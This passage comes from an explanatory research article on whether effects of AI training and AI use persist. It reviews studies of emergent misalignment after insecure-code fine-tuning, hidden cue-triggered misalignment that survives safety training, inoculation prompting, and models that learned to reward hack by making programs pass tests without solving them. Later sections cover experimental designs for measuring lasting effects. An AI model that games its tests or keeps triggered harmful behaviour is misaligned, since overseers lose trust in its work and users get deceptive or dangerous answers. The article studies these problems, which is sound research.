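| Medical documents filtered out | 0.10 | 1 |
| Filtered, then unlearned afterwards | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Individual medical tokens filtered out | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Filtered, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 | 20 |

A twentyfold increase is large, but 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what the model saw in pretraining. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested larger models and measured accuracy on questions about a different subject.

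This method fails the standard of retrain equivalence in the opposite direction from ordinary unlearning, because the model learns medicine more slowly than one that was never trained on the documents. Exposure to them has left a lasting effect, but one that the developer wants. Order also matters. With the same number of gradient ascent steps, starting later in pretraining made medicine harder to relearn, although in larger models starting earlier did less harm to other abilities.

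Marosi and Antal give a reason to expect any protection from filtering to weaken as models improve. In their experiments, the more a model had learned from the rest of its data, the less of the withheld data it needed to acquire the missing skill. They found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model after removing nearly all text about the programming language Rust from its training data. Filtering would then delay a capability rather than prevent it, and a skill that was hard for one generation of filtered models to relearn could be easy for the next.

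Filtering also can't handle removal requests that arrive after training. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found that keeping restricted concepts separate during pretraining worked better than removing them later. But it acknowledges that developers will still need unlearning for unforeseen restrictions. Most requests to erase personal data fall into this group, because the model has usually trained on the data before the person asks.

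## Does safety training undo earlier harmful training?

Harmful examples in a model's training data can change how it behaves. Stopping the harmful training doesn't undo this change, so developers train the model further on good examples. If A stands for harmful training and N for its absence, the repaired model has history AN. The repair is complete if this model behaves like one with history NN, which received the same good examples but never the harmful ones.

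### Insecure code and dangerous advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples.

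They measure it by having another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 percent were on 48 questions fixed in advance.

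The code alone doesn't explain the change, because the fine-tuned model showed little or no broad misalignment when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes that models learn from their data to act like different kinds of people, or "personas", some helpful and others careless or misleading. Training on insecure code given without a warning may push a model towards one of the careless or misleading personas, which then affects its answers on every subject.

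### Good examples after the bad ones

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training removes this behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked each of the eight selected questions 100 times, and ran the whole procedure three times. They also asked the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples.

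After training on 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because the harmful behaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the earlier harmful training data.

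This residue is small. Over three runs, 0.41 percent is about 10 misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one without the instruction. In one model shown in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Under the same instruction, 25 percent of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 90 percent of GPT-4o's training data and no further training followed. Judging by that figure, the later benign training removed more than 98 percent of the effect.

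The remaining effect is probably real, though. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, using a different set of benign examples, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model trained on up to about 43,000 benign examples. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate. A rate of 0.41 percent could matter in a system that answers millions of coding requests, but few of those requests would include questions like what the model would do as ruler of the world.

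### Good and bad examples together

In another test, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the benign chat into one dataset. The table compares the results with those of the sequential test.

| Model and training | Standard questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mixture | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
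| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mixture | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mixture | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code in the mixture | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the mixed test, the models trained on insecure code until the end, so it can't measure how much harmful behaviour remains after the harmful training stops. Only the sequential test measures that. The mixed test does show that benign data can hide harmful behaviour from standard questions. Citing the 22.3 percent as the harmful behaviour left after safety training would overstate the amount more than fiftyfold.

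A model can fit a mixed dataset by learning to respond badly to prompts that look like code and well to prompts that look like chat. The benign chat then does little to change its behaviour on code. In mixed training, each new example of insecure code also reinforces the link between coding and bad behaviour, while nothing reinforces it in the sequential test. That probably explains much of the difference between 22.3 and 0.41 percent.

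The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented tag that had no clear connection to the harmful behaviour. The researchers attached the tag to examples of risky financial advice and added clean data without it. Misalignment disappeared on every prompt without the tag, but stayed the same or became slightly stronger on prompts with it.

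Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, then leave it out when people use the model. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil seldom gave misaligned answers when given no instruction. But harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest, brought some of the misalignment back. Likewise, the "legitimate purpose" version of the insecure code had seemed harmless in 2025, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

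Some kinds of training make inoculation work better. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, 11.6 percent of its answers under the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false answers also helped. These results again concern behaviour that standard tests miss, and the models had no later training to remove it.

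### A larger residue after reinforcement learning

Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a much larger residue in a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid's team trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The models learned to "reward hack", or earn the reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. This training also made them misaligned in other ways.

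The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

This is better evidence of persistence than the mixed-data test because the safety training came after the harmful training. However, the 70 percent is the highest figure from several evaluations, and it is a share of the original effect, not of all answers. The safety training also didn't cover agentic tasks, so the behaviour may have persisted there because of that gap rather than because the behaviour is hard to correct. Repeating the experiment with agentic tasks in the safety training would help to distinguish these explanations.

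Earlier researchers had also shown that harmful behaviours deliberately planted in a model can survive several kinds of safety training.

### Models as springs

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a theory of why models return to old behaviour. They treat training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly, and fits large datasets at the expense of small ones. Pretraining data, $D_1$, are far more numerous than the examples used for safety training, $D_2$. If someone then adds a little new training data, the fit to both gets worse, at rates whose ratio is roughly

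$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to } D_2}{\text{loss of fit to } D_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

With a thousand times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model would lose its fit to the safety data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. The small safety dataset is like the softer of two joined springs, which stretches more when the pair is pulled.

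To test the theory, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later extended the theory to individual examples, proposing that those whose answers differ most from the safe model's predictions do most to return the model to its earlier behaviour.

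Elasticity should also make harmful training easy to reverse, because harmful fine-tuning uses little data compared with pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* by training three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmful advice and then on good advice. The misalignment rate fell back to its starting level within a few steps of training on good advice, however long the harmful training had lasted.

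But the theory treats the datasets as though the model compressed them all at once, so it can't account for their order, which matters in unlearning. It also assumes that the data are distributed in a certain way, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

### Equal behaviour, unequal relearning

Huang and colleagues looked for traces of earlier training in models whose measured behaviour had returned to its starting level. They calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of its first-stage training data. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B, converted to the typical probability of each token and averaged over three runs. One set of models was trained on harmful advice and then good advice, and the other on safe answers to dangerous requests and then unsafe ones.

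| First-stage training steps | Harmful advice | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 25.2% |
| 128 | 11.5% | 31.7% |
| 256 | 11.2% | 33.1% |
| 512 | 12.2% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 11.7% | 35.2% |

The jump after the first row is weak evidence of a trace, because the model with 0 steps also skipped the second stage. Training on good advice might make any advice on the same subjects more predictable, including bad advice. A model with the NN history, which had only the second stage, would be a better comparison. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is more informative. It is steady for safe answers but uneven for harmful advice.

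Huang and colleagues then trained the models on the first-stage data again. The longer a model had originally trained on harmful advice, the faster it became misaligned again, even though all the models started this last stage with similar scores. Similarly, models that had earlier received more safety training became safe again faster.

Their theory shows how models that behave alike can relearn at different speeds. In its simplest form, a model picks one answer from a list. Let $s$ be the probability that the answer is safe, $a_i$ the probability of answer $i$ among the safe answers, and $b_i$ its probability among the harmful ones. If answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the new training data, one small step of size $\eta$ changes $s$ by about

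$$\Delta s = \eta\,s(1-s)\left[\sum_i(a_i-b_i)p_i - s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2\right].$$

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 1 percent of the time and spread their safe answers evenly over 100 possibilities. The first model's harmful answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, while the second's are all the same because of its earlier training. If both models are then trained only on that one harmful answer, the first training step raises the second model's harmful rate about nine times as fast, a difference that counting harmful answers beforehand would not reveal.

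The formula also suggests that varied safety training should last longer, because $\sum_i a_i^2$ is large when a model's safe answers are all alike. Models that had learned one stock refusal did lose their safety faster than those that had learned refusals in many styles, even when the later training was on harmless instructions. These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm the mechanism, because Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure the theory's quantities in models of this size.

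Prompts can sometimes reveal a difference between models without retraining them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models that had different pretraining curricula and were then trained only on aligned examples. Their free-form answers were almost equally well aligned, but when prompts were designed to elicit misaligned text, such text was more probable after one curriculum than after the other.

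### Erosion or a bad persona?

Another explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training weakens the effects of earlier safety training. A base model, which has had only pretraining, readily continues harmful text because its data contained such text. Safety training suppresses this tendency, and training on insecure code reduces the suppression. On this account, the lasting state is what the model learned in pretraining, which safety training suppressed but did not remove.

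*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions safely, and that safe version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans, while the safe version assigned it a much lower probability. Other examples showed the same pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). This is consistent with insecure-code training eroding the earlier safety training, but they caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

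In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so erosion of that training can't be the whole explanation. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to bad personas, including a "toxic persona" that predicted whether a model would be misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona explanation more directly. It located a persona pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. After fine-tuning, three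 attempts to edit the misalignment out of the weights failed.

In this model, preventing the pattern worked better than repairing it afterward, but prevention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The results don't rule out a role for safety training, since Nadaf found the pattern in a model that had already had some.

Both processes may occur together. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of the weakened features made misaligned models behave well again.

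The conditional results fit the persona account better than erosion of safety training alone. If erosion were the only cause, the model should become less safe on all kinds of prompts. But the misalignment appears with a Python template or an invented tag and disappears without it, so the model must have learned a link between the cue and the bad behaviour.

### How easy is correction?

Several experiments suggest that correction is easy. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred benign examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad examples from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They then trained each misaligned model on good examples from one combination of subject and task. Almost any combination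 lowered the misalignment rate to near zero, even when it didn't match the harmful training.

The 240 test questions included all four tasks, which makes the result more convincing because misalignment had spread mainly between prompts that shared a task. But Askin and colleagues chose these questions to reach beyond the three training subjects, so they could have missed residual misalignment tied to medicine, finance or sport. Dubiński and colleagues also found near-zero rates on broad questions before they added the coding instruction.

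A quick correction can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for hysteresis by training a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice, which looked like a lasting benefit of the good training.

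But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. An apparent effect of training history can therefore come from a superficial difference between datasets. The result doesn't show that correction fails, because the model could still change in both directions. The experiment used one model and mostly one subject, although the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice.

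Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on either insecure or secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in both training runs. Three others showed the effect in one run. Susceptibility increased with size, so the effect's rarity in smaller models is little reassurance about larger ones. The low share is also specific to insecure code, since Askin and colleagues produced misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice.

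Stopping the harmful training early prevented significant misalignment in five of the seven runs where it otherwise appeared, while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. On average, models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But stopping early didn't protect every model against adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour. Under these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, whereas Qwen3-235B behaved much like the version that had completed the harmful training.

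## Which studies can detect effects that persist?

Persuasion experiments can measure lasting effects directly because they include a randomly chosen group that nobody tried to persuade. The studies of X's feed and of colonoscopy had no comparable group. The table compares designs that can detect at least some forms of persistence.

| Design | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assign unexposed people to all four histories | All four effects | Unexposed people are scarce, and each group gets only a quarter of them |
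| Give unexposed people access in random order (a staggered roll-out) | Onset effect, then total effect as exposure lengthens | The comparison ends once everyone has access |
| Withdraw the AI and follow former users beside a never-exposed group (an after-period) | Residual effect and how fast it fades | People drop out or find another AI |
| Give everyone both conditions in random order (a crossover) | Onset effect, from the first period | Lasting effects distort the second period |
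| Switch the AI on and off for a whole market (a switchback) | Immediate effect | Slow effects build up in both conditions |
| Compare long-term users with brand-new users while both have the AI | Total effect minus onset effect | It needs a steady supply of new users |
| Raise exposure, then lower it | Whether the outcome takes a different path back | A slow response can look like a threshold |
| Measure the stored state | What the AI left behind | The stored state may not affect the outcome |
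| Models: retrain without the data | Residual effect of the data | Retraining is costly, and runs differ by chance |
| Models: train on the same data in different orders | Effect of the order | Every order may leave the same trace |
| Models: compare relearning speed with a never-trained model | Traces hidden in the weights | General ability or damage also affects the speed |
| Models: use prompts that resemble the old data | Behaviour that appears only in context | Testers may not know the right cue |

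### Two coin tosses

In the most complete design, researchers recruit people who have never had the AI and randomly assign each person to have it or not in the first period, then independently do the same for the second. About a quarter of the participants end up with each exposure history, and comparing the groups at the end gives the total, onset, removal and residual effects. The researchers can also check after the first period that the AI had an effect before they take it away, which nobody could do for the long-term users in the X experiment.

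*Four Period Crossover Designs* (Reed, 2012) describes a medical version of this layout, published by Balaam in 1968, in which each patient receives one of four treatment sequences, AA, AB, BA or BB. If A means using the AI and B means going without it, these are the four exposure histories. Statisticians call an earlier treatment's influence on a later period "carryover". Reed treats carryover as a nuisance because it complicates the estimate of a treatment's effect, but it is the effect that a study of hysteresis is meant to measure.

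The usual analysis of such trials also makes an assumption that a study of hysteresis should test. Leaving aside differences between individuals, Reed's model of the second-period outcome is

$$Y = \mu + \pi + \tau_{\text{now}} + \lambda_{\text{before}},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $\pi$ is the effect of the period, $\tau$ is the effect of what a person has now, and $\lambda$ is the carryover from what they had before. Because $\tau$ and $\lambda$ simply add up, the onset and removal effects must be equal. Attitudes on X don't fit this model well, since they moved when people gained the algorithm and hardly moved when people lost it. With all four groups, researchers can subtract the removal effect from the onset effect to see whether the model holds. If it doesn't, they can still compare the groups directly.

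People who ignore their assignment can make an effect look more persistent than it is. Suppose an AI system raises an outcome by 6 points, and the effect disappears completely when people stop using it. If 30 percent of the people told to stop keep using it anyway, their group will still average 1.8 points above the never-exposed group, so researchers would find a residual effect of 1.8 points instead of 0 and a removal effect of 4.2 instead of 6. They therefore need to record what people actually use. Excluding those who kept using the AI wouldn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the rest in other ways.

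A firm that plans to give everyone the AI can still choose at random who gets it first. Employees who are waiting serve as the NN group, and the firm loses little by delaying their access. To learn which effects persist after the AI is removed, the firm would also have to take it away from some early users while other employees were still waiting.

### Crossover trials and the washout problem

In a crossover trial, half of the participants start with the AI and half without it, and then they swap. Each person serves as their own comparison, which makes the results more precise. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a survey experiment that asked people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. On a three-point scale, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 points in the first period (standard error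 0.070). Combining both periods gave an estimate of 0.278 points (standard error 0.033). Reaching that precision with the first period alone would have taken about four and a half times as many people.

The extra precision comes at the price of an assumption. Let $\tau$ be the effect of the treatment, and let $\delta$ be the carryover from the control condition minus the carryover from the treatment. Liu and Zhang show that averaging the two periods estimates

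$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The estimate is unbiased if both conditions leave equal carryover. That is plausible when a trial compares two wordings of a survey question, but less plausible when it compares having an AI system with not having one. In the invented feed example, suppose that one period with the algorithm raises the opinion score from 50 to 56, and that 5 of those 6 points remain after withdrawal. In the first period, people with the algorithm score 6 points higher than people without it. In the second, those who have just gained it average 56 and those who have just lost it average 55, a difference of 1 point. Averaging the two differences gives an estimate of 3.5 points, little more than half the true effect of 6 points.

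Clinical trials try to avoid carryover with a washout period, a gap between the two treatments in which the effect of the first can disappear. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks for washouts long enough for "complete reversibility of drug effect", and for evidence before the trial that the planned washout is long enough. A washout therefore suits effects that researchers already know are temporary. If they don't know whether an AI system's effects last, relying on a washout assumes that they don't. *Best Practices for Microbiome Study Design in Companion Animal Research* gives the extreme example of a treatment that clears an animal of parasites, after which the animal can't serve as an untreated control, however long the researchers wait.

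Some trials discard the first measurements after each switch instead of leaving a gap between treatments. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that this requires an untestable assumption about how long the carryover lasts.

The standard test for carryover can miss a large carryover effect. Liu and Zhang took the survey data and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had rated "welfare" first. This created an artificial carryover effect about 70 percent as large as the effect of the wording, but the test didn't detect it. An analyst who trusted the test would have combined both periods and estimated an effect of about 0.18 points instead of 0.28. Liu and Zhang advise researchers to justify the assumption of equal carryover from what they know about the subject, and to report how much unequal carryover would overturn their conclusion. In the original survey,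 the difference in carryover between the two question orders would have to be about 0.56 points, twice the estimated effect, to reduce that effect to zero.

In a two-period crossover, researchers also can't distinguish carryover from a treatment that works differently in the second period, as the FDA notes. Adding the AA and NN groups solves this, because the AN and NN groups are both without the AI in the second period and differ only in whether they had it in the first.

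Switchback experiments have a similar weakness. They turn a feature on and off for a whole city or market, which is useful when users affect one another, for instance by competing for the same taxis. Left on, the feed algorithm that pushes opinions by 1 point a week, with a half-life of 10 weeks, eventually shifts them by about 15 points. If researchers switch it on and off in alternate weeks, opinions eventually move back and forth between 7.2 and 7.7 points above their original level, so the weeks with the algorithm end only 0.5 points higher than the weeks without it.

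### Google's after-periods

Researchers at Google set out to measure a form of carryover by testing whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. A long experiment with two groups wasn't enough, because the direct effect of changing the ads varied with the season and with other updates, and even small variations could hide any learning (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*).

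They solved this by showing both groups the same ads after the experiment ended and continuing to compare them. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked must come from what they had seen during the experiment. This later comparison measures the residual effect, which is AN minus NN in terms of exposure histories.

The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the experiment ends, often after several months. The effect may also fade during the measurement. If it halves every four weeks, its average over the first four weeks after withdrawal is 72 percent of its size on the day of withdrawal.

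Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison to track users' learning as it happened. Each day, they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that almost always saw the ordinary ads, and showed them the changed ads for that day only. Users in the main experiment had been seeing the changed ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so the difference between them reflected the ads they had seen before. For ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

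Google identified users by cookies, small files that a browser stores, so anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out of the long-term group. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because ad quality predicted how people's clicking changed, and there is no obvious reason for ad quality to predict biases in the cookies. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the findings led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

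Lasting effects can also spoil later, unrelated experiments. Kohavi (2012) describes a 47-day experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The two groups kept visiting at different rates for about three weeks after it ended. In another case, a bug gave some users a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered after three months. Bing often reused the same groups of users, so the next experiment could start with groups that already differed. Randomly reassigning users for each experiment makes the comparison fair by spreading the affected people across both groups, but the control group still contains people with earlier exposure.

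*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) estimates user learning without additional groups, by tracking how the difference between the treatment and control groups changes during an ordinary experiment. A seasonal change in the treatment's effect can be mistaken for learning, although the paper reports that large errors of this kind are rare in practice.

Experiments can also run for longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platform experiments typically last between three days and three months. Most of the experts thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change seldom point in opposite directions, but there are exceptions. When Facebook stopped sending people its less relevant notifications, they at first spent less time on it, but after a year they spent more than the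 control group. The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could be over twice as large after a year as after two months.

These experiments mostly measure engagement and revenue, so they are weak evidence about opinions or skills. Companies also tend to stop experiments that produce very large effects, so long-run data leave out those cases. A long experiment measures the total effect, so it would still need to continue measuring after the AI is removed to show how much of that effect lasts.

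*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) explains that a study can also miss an effect when people leave. Suppose that 1,000 users each click 10 times a week, and that a change makes 200 of them quit. If the others continue as before, the average per active user stays at 10, but the weekly total falls from 10,000 clicks to 8,000.

### Two paths and what lies between them

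Raising people's exposure and then lowering it can reveal a threshold, if each level lasts long enough for the outcome to settle. Researchers could move people from no AI use to a quarter, half, three quarters and full use, then back down through the same steps, and compare the outcomes at half use on the way up and on the way down. A second group that stays at half use throughout would show how much the outcome changes with time alone.

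How researchers measure the gap between the two paths also matters, because a sizeable area between them doesn't require a long memory. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave an AI agent an artificial mood score and led it through a 25-turn conversation that became hostile and then friendly. The area between the score's falling and rising paths was 6.85 when the mood was set to resist change moderately and 21.19 when it was set to resist change strongly. It was still 4.36 in a version whose score depended only on the previous turn.

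Subaharan's measure compares the two paths at the same elapsed time, but a test for hysteresis should compare them at the same level of hostility. With high resistance, the mood did not recover by the end of the conversation in any of five runs. It would take more friendly turns to tell whether the mood was recovering slowly or was stuck.

Measuring the stored state directly can provide evidence that outcomes alone can't. The FDA suggests checking a washout by showing that no drug is detectable when the second period starts. A researcher studying a feed can compare follow lists before and after exposure, and one studying a chatbot can check which notes it has saved about the user. Beliefs and skills are harder to inspect, although faster relearning can reveal a skill that a performance test misses.

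Finding a stored state doesn't show that it sustains the effect. To test this, researchers could switch off the algorithm for everyone and, for a random half, also undo the follows that the algorithm had prompted. If opinions returned to normal faster in that half, the follow list was helping to sustain the shift. If opinions in both halves changed at the same rate, something else was sustaining it, such as the beliefs themselves.

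### Models can be copied

Researchers can copy a model before training it, so they can always start again from an unexposed copy. They can give each of four copies one of the four exposure histories, using harmful examples as A and neutral ones as N. Every copy should train for the same number of steps, unlike in the logic experiment with the β setting. Researchers should also repeat each history several times, because models trained the same way still differ by chance.

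For unlearning, the best comparison is a model trained without the deleted data. If that data was used only in fine-tuning, the developer can make this model by taking a copy saved before fine-tuning and repeating fine-tuning without it. When this is impossible, researchers can follow Yu and colleagues and apply the same unlearning method to models trained on the same data in different orders. Large differences between the results show that at least some of the models differ from one trained without the deleted data, but models that agree may all have kept the same traces of it.

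A relearning test needs a comparison model that has never seen the deleted data but is otherwise about as capable as the unlearned model, because general ability and damage from unlearning both affect how fast a model learns.

Harmful behaviour may also appear only when a prompt resembles the old training data, as with the Python template that revealed traces of training on insecure code. Testers need many such prompts if the behaviour is rare. At the rate of 0.41 percent that Dubiński and colleagues found, a tester needs about 730 independent answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one misaligned answer:

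$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{730} \approx 0.95.$$

At a tenth of that rate, roughly what the same model showed on standard questions, the number is about 7,300. A clean result from a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has gone. Varying the questions also helps, because the behaviour may appear on only a few of them. This method can't find a cue that nobody thinks of testing, and an outside evaluator may not know what the old training data contained.

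### When the gap shrinks, who moved?

Even with a proper control group, researchers can misread how an effect changes over time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues address this in a framework called Residual Human States, which treats what a person carries forward from using AI as a set of separate qualities. These can include competence, judgement, reliance on AI, motivation, bias and control over one's own decisions. The same history of AI use may improve one quality and worsen another, so a study should measure more than one outcome.

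If $X_t$ is the average of one such quality at time $t$ after the interaction, and $D_t$ is the residual effect, the change in that effect between two times is

$$D_2 - D_1 = \left(X_2^{\text{AI}} - X_1^{\text{AI}}\right) - \left(X_2^{\text{comparison}} - X_1^{\text{comparison}}\right).$$

The gap can shrink because the people who used the AI return to their earlier state, or because the comparison group moves towards them. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment on psychology myths, most of the shrinkage came from change in the neutral comparison group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data, including people who missed some of the surveys, and estimated that this group accounted for about 62 percent of the shrinkage. If the people who dropped out of that group had kept believing the myth more firmly than the model assumed, the share could be as low as 39 percent.

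The best estimate of the AI's lasting effect is still the 20.8-point gap that remained after two months. Changes in the comparison group don't justify going back to the original, larger estimate, because if belief would have fallen anyway, the AI didn't cause that part of the improvement.

The framework also names the possible results. "Appropriation" means people end up more capable after using AI than they would have been without it, and "displacement" means they end up less capable. "Preservation" means AI improved their work while they had it and left their unaided ability unchanged. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues don't accept a non-significant difference as evidence of preservation. For example, they don't apply the term to the GPT-4 tutor, because there was no agreed standard for how small a difference in exam scores must be to count as negligible. Even with the framework, whether a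 study can show what caused a difference depends on its design.

### Showing that nothing remains

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with an important one. Suppose an AI system leaves a residual effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift in opinion when X users switched the algorithm on, and a study compares 200 former users with 200 people who never had it. The standard error is 0.10, so the study has only about a 22 percent chance of finding a significant effect. In the other 78 percent of cases, a careless reader would wrongly conclude that no effect remained.

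To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest effect they would ignore in either direction, and then run two tests, one of whether the true effect is above the lower limit and one of whether it is below the upper limit. At the usual 5 percent level, both tests succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. The FDA requires drug companies to state the margin in the trial's plan and justify it clinically, and it considers it inappropriate to claim equivalence because a difference was not significant.

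In the myth experiment, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested whether the AI correction's advantage over the textbook passage had stayed the same over two months. They estimated that it had shrunk by 1.6 points, with a 90 percent interval from a 4.1-point increase to a 7.2-point decrease. Whether that counts as staying the same depends heavily on the margin, the largest change the test treats as negligible.

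| Margin | Is the whole interval inside? | P value |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | No | 0.156 |
| ±7.5 points | Yes | 0.041 |
| ±10 points | Yes | 0.007 |

The initial advantage was 9.8 points, so with a margin of 7.5 points, losing three quarters of that advantage would count as no change. The researchers also chose the margins after the data were available. They conclude only that they detected no change.

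The same method strengthens one result from X. When people switched the algorithm off, their opinions moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a 90 percent interval from about −0.02 to 0.05. The whole interval lies within ±0.06, half the effect of switching the algorithm on, so the removal effect seems to have been small, though this doesn't show that the total effect was small.

The FDA warns that many flaws in a trial bias it toward finding equivalence. Missing data and participants who ignore their assignment, for example, often make the groups look more alike. In a withdrawal study, these flaws can hide a real effect of removing the AI, and readers might then wrongly conclude that the AI's effect persisted.

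### How many people does it take?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2},$$

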